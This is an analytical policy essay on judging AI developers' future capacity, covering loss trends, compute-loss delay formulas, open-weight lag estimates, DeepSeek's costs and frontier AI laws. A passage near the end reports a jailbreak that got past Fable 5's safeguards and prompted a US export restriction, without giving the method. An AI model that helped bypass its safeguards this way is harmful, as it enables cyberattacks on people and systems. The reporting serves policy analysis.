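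A new kind of evidence appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in six months than it did in the three years before the change.

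A forecast that extrapolates from a sevenfold acceleration could overestimate future capacity. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, much of the jump came from a backlog and won't repeat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set was small and that a change in how the models split text into fragments may have distorted some comparisons, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

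Loss also misses what models gain in later training. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of that improvement came after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, also notes that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve problems.

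Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models doesn't show up in their base models' loss, which anyone can measure. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). An analyst who tracked only the loss of Chinese base models would therefore miss roughly half of the progress.

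### How long does losing chips delay a developer?

A simple model puts compute and methods together. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and its methods become $a$ times more efficient each year. Its effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, then grows by a factor of $ga$ a year. Suppose too that a given capability needs a fixed amount of effective compute. If somebody cuts the developer's compute by a factor $k$ and it then grows at the same rate as before, the developer has to wait until growth has made up the loss. That takes $\Delta$ years, where $(ga)^\Delta = k$, so

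$$\Delta = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g + \ln a}$$

Losing the same share of compute delays a developer longer if it is growing more slowly. A developer whose compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year ($g = 4$) and whose efficiency triples each year ($a = 3$) is delayed by $\ln 4 / \ln 12 = 0.56$ years, or about 6.7 months, if it loses three quarters of its compute ($k = 4$). If its compute would only double each year, the delay is $\ln 4 / \ln 6 = 0.77$ years, or about 9.3 months.

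Both values of $g$ are reasonable. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) puts the recent growth of training compute at around 3.5 times a year, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With $k = 4$, the delay in months is:

| | $a = 2$ | $a = 3$ | $a = 6$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
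| $g = 2$ | 12.0 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| $g = 4$ | 8.0 | 6.7 | 5.2 |

Because of the logarithm, large errors in the chip count become modest errors in time. If none of the smuggled chips had reached China, Epoch AI's median estimate implies that a typical Chinese developer would have been delayed by about two months, at $g = 4$ and $a = 3$. The ends of its interval imply one month and four months. The delay would be longer for a laboratory that got most of its chips from smugglers.

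The formula can be badly wrong, mostly because $g$, $a$ and $k$ affect one another. If a restriction slows the growth of compute, the delay keeps getting longer. If a developer's $g$ falls from 4 to 2, with no initial loss, a capability that was two years away arrives about nine months late, and one that was four years away arrives about 19 months late.

Fewer chips may also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. Davidson raises the possibility that many improvements only work, or can only be discovered, at larger scales. If losing three quarters of its chips also reduces a developer's $a$ from 3 to 2, a capability two years away arrives 12.7 months late instead of 6.7. Scarcity could also speed up the discovery of better methods by forcing engineers to be more economical.

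A company can also protect its most important project. If it loses half its chips but stops serving free users, its next training run may be unaffected. And a developer that is behind can copy methods the leaders have published or distil their models, so part of its $a$ comes from other developers' chips. For these reasons, the formula is most useful for finding which assumption a forecast depends on, and is not accurate enough to show that a policy caused a 6.7-month delay.

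### How far behind are the released models?

A second approach measures capability lag directly, without considering inputs. The analyst takes an open-weight model's score and looks up when a closed model first reached it. Because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, many people interpret this lag as how far China is behind the United States.

UK AISI did this in July 2026 for its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Epoch AI did it in October for GLM-5.3, also on cyber, and in May for overall capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an overall index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight benchmarks with private questions to nine with public ones.

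| Analysis | What it measured | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

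The estimates vary partly by subject. Open models seem to be further behind in cyber than overall, and even within cyber, UK AISI found a lag of four or five months on short tasks and almost seven for GLM-5.2 on long attacks. The difference between public and private benchmarks is more troubling, because if the makers of open models train on public questions more than their rivals do, public benchmarks make open models look closer to their rivals than they are.

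The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and 93 days on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, even if nothing changes about the current model or Moonshot. Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with each release cycle. An analyst who measures just after a Chinese release will therefore find a smaller gap than one who measures just before it.

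Analysts also choose different closed models for comparison. Raschka counts only those that the public can use. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, so Raschka's rule would have excluded it until wider release. The model would still matter a great deal in a comparison of what developers could build.

The same lag in months represents a larger gap in ability when the leaders improve faster. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

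Trends in the lag have been poor guides so far. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one Artificial Analysis index, which projected a lag of zero on December 3. Dborin did not believe the projection, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure for the lag on that date was three months, on a related index from the same company.

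Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compares this estimate with Kimi K3, which was released ten weeks later. The model was strong overall, but UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leaders in cyber, so it did not disprove Amodei's estimate. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, near the low end of his range.

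### Why a release lag is not a gap in capacity

How far a developer's released models trail the leaders reflects how it used its resources and what it chose to publish, so the lag does not measure its capacity. On December 3, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the leaders, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet Amazon is one of five companies that together own over two thirds of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and no plausible estimate of Moonshot's chips comes close to Amazon's.

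Companies also hold models back. OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model ahead of anything the company had released, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Leaders and followers both do this, so the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than the visible one. If the leader holds a model for six months before release and the follower releases its model immediately, a visible lag of three months means a real lag of nine.

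A lag also reflects the past, because the model that produces today's score was trained on chips its developer obtained months or years ago, while a forecast depends on the chips the developer will have next. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader, and both have effective compute growing 12-fold a year ($g = 4$, $a = 3$). If the follower's supply of chips stops growing, so that only its methods improve, it will be almost ten months behind a year later. Its lag on the day the supply stopped growing would not reveal this, since a follower with plenty of new chips on order could also be three months behind.

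Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows that something can be done, often knows roughly how, and can distil the leader's models. A follower may therefore stay a short way behind for years without ever being able to take the lead. This matters a great deal to a government asking whether a competitor could overtake its own companies.

### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, people tried to infer a developer's capacity from one release. DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks. Reports spread that it had cost less than $6 million to train. On January 27, the American chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company.

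The figure was real, but it was for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million if priced as though DeepSeek had rented the chips at $2 an hour. The total leaves out salaries and, as the report notes, earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000, as DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that September.

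Outsiders could check whether the chip-hours were plausible. A common rule estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of text). V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. This rate is a third of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic and a sixth of its peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Good engineers can achieve this, so the cost claim did not require hidden chips.

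The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 training run was a poor guide to the company's capacity. According to press and industry reports at the time, DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H800s used for V3. If that was right, and if all the chips were as fast as an H800 (many were probably slower), the run used about 0.6% of what they could do in a year. A reader who thought $6 million was all a company needed to build such a model would have overestimated how many other companies could do the same and underestimated what DeepSeek could do next.

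Many investors and commentators concluded that compute mattered less than they had thought and that American restrictions on chips had failed. Amodei disagreed in an essay published that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, so its low cost was about in line with the trend. In his view, R1 looked impressive because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and a little spending still bought large gains for anyone with a good base model. Later gains would cost far more, so chips would matter more.

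Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objected that Amodei was comparing DeepSeek's published cost with a vague figure for Anthropic's own model, "a few $10M's", and was relying on unpublished tests to call V3 the weaker model. The objection has force because both affect the conclusion. Suppose Anthropic's model cost $30 million ten months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year and a model of V3's quality needed half as much compute, as Amodei supposed, V3 should have cost $4.7 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported. If costs fall threefold a year and V3 was as good as Anthropic's model, it should have cost $12 million, and DeepSeek was about twice as efficient as expected. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the first result. But even the second does not come close to showing that chips had stopped mattering.

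The H800 passes data between chips more slowly than the H100, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *DeepSeek FAQ* that many of V3's design choices made sense only as ways around that limit. If he is right, the restrictions left DeepSeek with less compute but also raised its $a$. A formula that treats $k$ and $a$ as independent would then overstate the delay.

People disagreed about how close R1 had come to the closed models. Raschka puts it 130 days behind them, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* concludes that R1 never caught up with o1 on a different set of tasks. Eleven months after o1 first appeared, DeepSeek's improved version of R1 and several other Chinese models still had not caught up with it on those tasks.

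Later releases support neither of the stronger readings. In UK AISI's tests in mid-2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier on short cyber tasks. It did worse on simulated networks, where it scored below a model seven months older that was not among the leaders even when it was released. DeepSeek had not overtaken the American companies, and Z.ai had passed it in cyber capability, but Chinese developers as a group had not fallen far behind.

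In his essay, Amodei predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, and that restrictions could determine whether China had those chips. By Epoch AI's figures, China probably had between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Many companies shared them, though, and no public estimate shows how many a single developer could gather for one project.

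## Why make the developer the target, and what speaks against it?

A government can regulate a developer without forecasting what it will build. It can choose companies by something measurable, such as their spending on AI research, and require them to report what they are doing. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Many of the duties they discuss would still concern models, but they would apply to a company because of its size, not because one of its models had crossed a threshold.

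### Why model thresholds go wrong

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to determine which models they cover. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Most of the bill's supporters saw this number as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, and nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point. In September 2024, the month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to think, and a threshold for training compute doesn't count compute used after training.

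Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Compute is very useful as a measure because developers can track it and can estimate it before training starts. But the amount needed for a given capability changes every year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024 takes about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026 and $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ in 2028. Meanwhile chips get cheaper, so more ordinary companies can afford $10^{26}$ FLOP. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models and catches more harmless ones.

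The drafts of SB 1047 show how hard it is to protect small companies without missing dangerous models. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a $10^{26}$-FLOP model from 2024, which would have included efficient models from new developers. The final version dropped that clause and exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. This would have protected small companies as compute became cheaper, but it would also have exempted a cheap model with dangerous abilities.

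Even measuring compute requires difficult choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs, the compute that another model used to write training data, and the learning a model does after release. In 2025, observers thought that post-training used 10% to 20% of a leading model's training compute. If a developer uses $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for pre-training and this is 85% of the total, the total is $1.06 \times 10^{26}$, and the model is over the threshold only if post-training counts. A law can settle these questions, but states may settle them differently, and companies can plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

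A rule that requires a report for each new model must define "new". Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and give them new tools. If every small change counted, they would always be reporting. If only training from scratch counted, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would need no report because it has the same base model as its predecessor, even though it scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids the need for this definition. A company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or using. It would also report before major decisions that were likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

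Lawmakers could avoid proxies by regulating models that show a dangerous capability, but this gives developers a reason not to test for one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that thorough tests would reveal such a capability, and being covered by the law would cost it $20 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $6 million, on top of the price of the tests. A law that covers the company because of its size removes this reason not to test, since the company pays the $20 million either way. The company may still avoid testing because a bad result could force it to delay a product. Government testers can help with that, but only if they have access to the model.

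### Risks that belong to no single model

Besides the theft of a training method, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two failures inside a company that no test of a released model would reveal: an employee sabotages the systems that keep the company's models safe, or the developer quietly abolishes its own internal checks.

Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. In one of their examples, a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Both might pass separate tests, even though the agent could use the weaker model's information. Dozens of small models working together could also be dangerous, even if none of them used enough compute to cross a threshold.

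A company may also use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would apply the same standards to internal use. ARI argues that internal models can become dangerously capable before the public has access to any of them.

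### The argument from timing

Open-weight models add a further argument for targeting the developer, because nobody can recall them once they are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) compares possible thresholds partly by when each can be measured. A developer can estimate its compute before training, but it can get test results only once it has a model, and it learns how many people use the model only after release. A law can hardly impose a duty on a company before the company can know it is covered.

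CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights were released, too late to stop the model from spreading. If a law had already covered the developer, it could have required the tests before release.

This is a strong argument for having rules in place early but a weaker one for choosing developers by size, because a law could instead require anyone who publishes weights to test them first. Such a law would also cover small laboratories, but it would impose tests on many people whose models are harmless.

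### A sample trigger, and the developers it misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Such models learn from broad data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't insist on the figure, and say lawmakers could count only spending on compute. They expect such a rule to need updating less often than a compute threshold, since the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do.

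Bommasani and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier, in a report Newsom had requested when he vetoed SB 1047. They call general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". They point out that small organisations can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek did, and that even Anthropic and OpenAI were fairly small by measures such as headcount. A threshold based on company size might miss these firms and catch a huge retailer only experimenting with AI.

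The two positions are closer than they look, because Bommasani and colleagues are warning mainly about ordinary measures of size, while the sample trigger counts only spending on general-purpose AI and so would leave out the retailer. DeepSeek is also a less clear example than it seems, because it was small in staff and in the published cost of one training run but much larger in compute. If the reports that it had around 50,000 chips were right, renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would have cost about $880 million. Some of its chips were probably slower and cheaper, and some were used to serve customers, but its spending may not have been far below $1 billion.

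Z.ai is a better example for the objection. It published what CAISI called the most cyber-capable open-weight model after a year with $105 million in revenue. That is about a fifth of the $500 million at which the main duties of California's current law begin.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They write that entity-based regulation may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely to models behind the frontier. They still think it would be necessary, because the leading companies will pose risks that others do not. For the remaining risks, they say they have no very good answer, and they mainly recommend spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. They were thinking of biological weapons and treated this spread as a future possibility. GLM-5.3 has since brought it much closer in cyber.

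### Evasion, weak evidence and punishment in advance

A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking law, for instance, has tests for whether companies are under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few firms are at the frontier that cheating would be obvious. California's current law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates along with its own. Still, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just under the compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Staying under the compute threshold is harder to prevent, since a company that trains a slightly smaller model breaks no rule.

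A more serious difficulty is that evidence about plans is weak. A regulator can apply the words "plans to spend" in the sample trigger to an American company because it can demand to see the company's budget. For a Chinese company, officials would have to rely on estimates as uncertain as those of smuggled chips. A budget also shows only what a company is trying to build, and the company may not succeed.

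It may also seem unfair to burden a company because of something it has not built. How unfair depends on the burden. Suppose that a developer may, with probability $p$, build a system that will cause $10 billion of damage unless somebody prevents it. A measure that costs $c$ and has a chance $e$ of preventing the damage is worthwhile if

$$p \times e \times \$10\text{ billion} > c$$

If regular reports cost $5 million and have a 10% chance of preventing the damage, they are worthwhile whenever $p$ is above 0.5%. If a ban on training costs $2 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing the damage, it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 40%. Weak evidence may therefore be enough to justify asking a company for reports but far from enough to justify a ban. It may also be far from enough to justify cutting a company off from chips or customers, which governments have done to several named developers.

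ARI deals with the problem by separating who is covered from what they must do. It selects developers partly by their spending, but bases its safety standards on what models can do and how developers behave, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities". An emergency order to stop work would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so.

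Entity-based rules can also produce some of the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed. The report presents the law partly as a way out, because it requires companies to disclose information that later rules can use.

### How existing laws mix the two targets

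California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers whose revenue in the previous year was above $500 million. SB 53 therefore uses revenue, the kind of ordinary company measure that Bommasani and colleagues warned about, but only to narrow the group that the compute threshold has already selected.

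Many of the duties in California's AI safety law apply to the company as a whole. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, these summaries are due every three months, or at another interval the developer specifies.

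The problem of defining a new model remains, because SB 53 also requires a public report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model. Each large developer must define in its own framework which modifications count as substantial. That is flexible, but two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

Legislators narrowed the law before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have just met the lower threshold, though the company would also have needed a model above the compute threshold to be covered. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department now reviews the definitions each year but can only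 recommend changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up with the same two thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an earlier draft had a separate category for distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, probably because of DeepSeek. Legislators dropped that category. Developers must register by January 1, 2027, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

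Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law for frontier developers that earn more than $500 million. From 2028, it will require an annual independent audit of their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies these laws cover. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public list had only three models above $10^{26}$ FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and CSIS concluded that the thresholds would in practice reach only those two companies. But Chip Dispatch names Anthropic as well as OpenAI among the companies that must register in New York. The accounts probably differ because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. Based on experience with an earlier New York AI law, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may achieve little if companies alone decide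 whether it applies to them.

The EU's AI Act is more clearly about models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek's V3 used about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The Commission could have designated it, but California could not cover a similar model without changing its law.

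Developers covered by the Act can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which does address future capacity. Signatories must divide risks into tiers and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. Developers have the best information about their own future capacity, but they also have an interest in the forecast, since an early date invites scrutiny and a late one may worry investors.

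Some developers now assess their models together. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. ARI would go further on research automated by AI, requiring every covered developer to send the government confidential figures each quarter on the extent of that automation and to report any major change within four business days.

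### Two laboratories, seven rules

Two hypothetical companies are subject to all of these rules. One of them, Birch, earns $3 billion a year and spends $2 billion on general-purpose AI research, including $600 million on compute for training. It trains many small models for its own use, none with more than $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At the price DeepSeek gave for V3, the largest would cost about $8 million to train.

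Cedar has 40 employees and hardly any revenue. It takes an open-weight model that somebody else trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and spends $4 million training it to find and exploit software flaws. That pays for about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ more FLOP. Cedar then publishes the weights. The table includes a Michigan bill that CSIS describes, which had not passed by mid-2026, and a hypothetical rule based on a cyber test.

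| Rule | What triggers it | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model over $10^{26}$ FLOP that cost over $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 and RAISE, main duties | A model over $10^{26}$ FLOP, and over $500 million in revenue | Not covered | Not covered |
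| EU AI Act, strictest duties | A model over $10^{25}$ FLOP, or designation | Only by designation | Only by designation |
| Michigan bill | A model with over $5 million of compute, and over $100 million across all models in a year | Covered | Not covered |
| ARI's proposal | A model of at least $10^{26}$ FLOP, and at least $100 million on training in a year | Not covered | Not covered |
| Imaginary cyber test | Any model that passes | Unknown until tested | Covered |

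The American state laws don't cover Cedar because it meets neither of their two conditions. They don't cover Birch because they require both, and Birch has $3 billion in revenue but no model above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Requiring both keeps the number of covered companies small, as intended, but it also exempts any company that falls below just one threshold. Only rules based on total spending cover Birch. Covering it is useful if its many small models are dangerous together or if it has discovered a valuable training method, but wasteful if it is just inefficient.

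The cyber test catches Cedar only if somebody runs it before Cedar publishes its model. Designation under the EU Act has the same weakness, because officials would probably first hear of the model when it was published. Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law about the largest models could create "a false sense of security" while smaller ones became just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to a threshold for company size.

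A law could cover any company that spends over $1 billion and also any developer whose open-weight model passes the test. To avoid testing every hobbyist's model, it could use compute as a simple first filter, the only use Bommasani and colleagues recommend for it. A threshold of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would send Cedar's model for testing if the rule counts the original training as well as Cedar's own. With methods improving threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall to about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP a year later to keep catching models of the same ability. The lower threshold would also catch many more harmless models.

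### What banks and medicines suggest

Finance is the closest precedent for regulating by company. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely than smaller ones, whether or not any of their products has done harm. ARI models its proposed team of government examiners on this system. Other financial rules apply to an activity, so consumer protections can cover a loan no matter who makes it.

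Banking also shows that a firm just below a size threshold can endanger others. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. When it failed the following March, the government considered the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all its depositors, including those above the normal insurance limit.

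Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, whose medicines regulators approve one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, while a medicine that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. The comparison with banks fits a closed model, which the developer keeps running, changing and securing. An open-weight model is more like a medicine, except that anyone who has it can alter it. Closer supervision of Z.ai could affect what it publishes next, but not the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

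## Which kind of judgment has US national-security policy acted on?

American officials cannot supervise Z.ai, but in 2025 and 2026 they restricted what American companies could sell to it, and they also restricted American AI companies directly. Most of these decisions rested on judgments about a company or a country. In the clearest exception, officials acted on a flaw found in a particular model. That case involved two American models, and the restriction lasted 18 days.

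| Instrument | Judgment about | Main reason given | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce letter on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Released models | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Lifted on June 30 |
| Entity List: Zhipu (Z.ai) | Developer | Helping China's military | In force since January 2025 |
| Entity List: DeepSeek | Developer | Helping China's military, by one official's account | Approved but apparently unpublished |
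| List of Chinese military companies | Developers and other firms | Ties to the Chinese state or army | Includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Developer | Fear that Anthropic would limit what Claude does | Upheld in September; rehearing requested |
| Chip export controls | A country's capacity | China's access to advanced computing | Looser on some sales, tighter on rentals |

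### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to submit models for voluntary safety testing 30 days before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Ten days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its new consumer model, or Mythos 5, which Anthropic says has weaker safeguards. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

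The two sides described the evidence differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a jailbreak of Fable 5 that made a "cyber weapon" usable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

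Both accounts could be true. A tester usually demonstrates a jailbreak on a few requests, and the flaws found that way may be trivial even if the same jailbreak would work for everything Fable 5 can do. Anthropic's argument about marginal risk covers only the flaws the tester found. A better test would use the jailbreak on tasks that Anthropic's strongest models can do and GPT-5.5 can't. Such tasks probably exist, since Mythos Preview had scored well above GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. If a jailbroken Fable 5 did no better on them than GPT-5.5, withdrawing it removed little risk. The public argument instead relied on descriptions of the jailbreak from Anthropic, which had a product to sell, and from the administration, which was already fighting Anthropic in court.

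Officials were not acting on capability alone, either. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. According to Sacks, it acted because Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, so the decision involved a judgment about the developer's behavior.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers that risk plausible but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide rule. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software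 remotely is not an export.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address the danger. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the order cut off foreign cyber defenders who wanted to find and repair flaws. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though Anthropic says it has the stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials were by then basing their decisions mainly on who the users were. On June 30, Commerce lifted the restriction, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without any such letter.

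The letter worked only because both models ran on Anthropic's own servers. It would have done almost nothing about an open-weight model.

### Putting a developer on a list

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, saying its AI research was helping to modernise China's military. That claim concerns the company's work and whom it serves, so no benchmark score could confirm or refute it. Commerce is likely to refuse any American firm a licence to supply Z.ai. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions of any kind since 2024, which is wrong unless "sanctions" excludes the Entity List.

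A government can also make this kind of judgment and not act on it. In 2025 a committee of officials from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Commerce had still not published the additions the following June, according to Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. People familiar with the matter said Commerce was holding back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was apparently still unlisted in early December.

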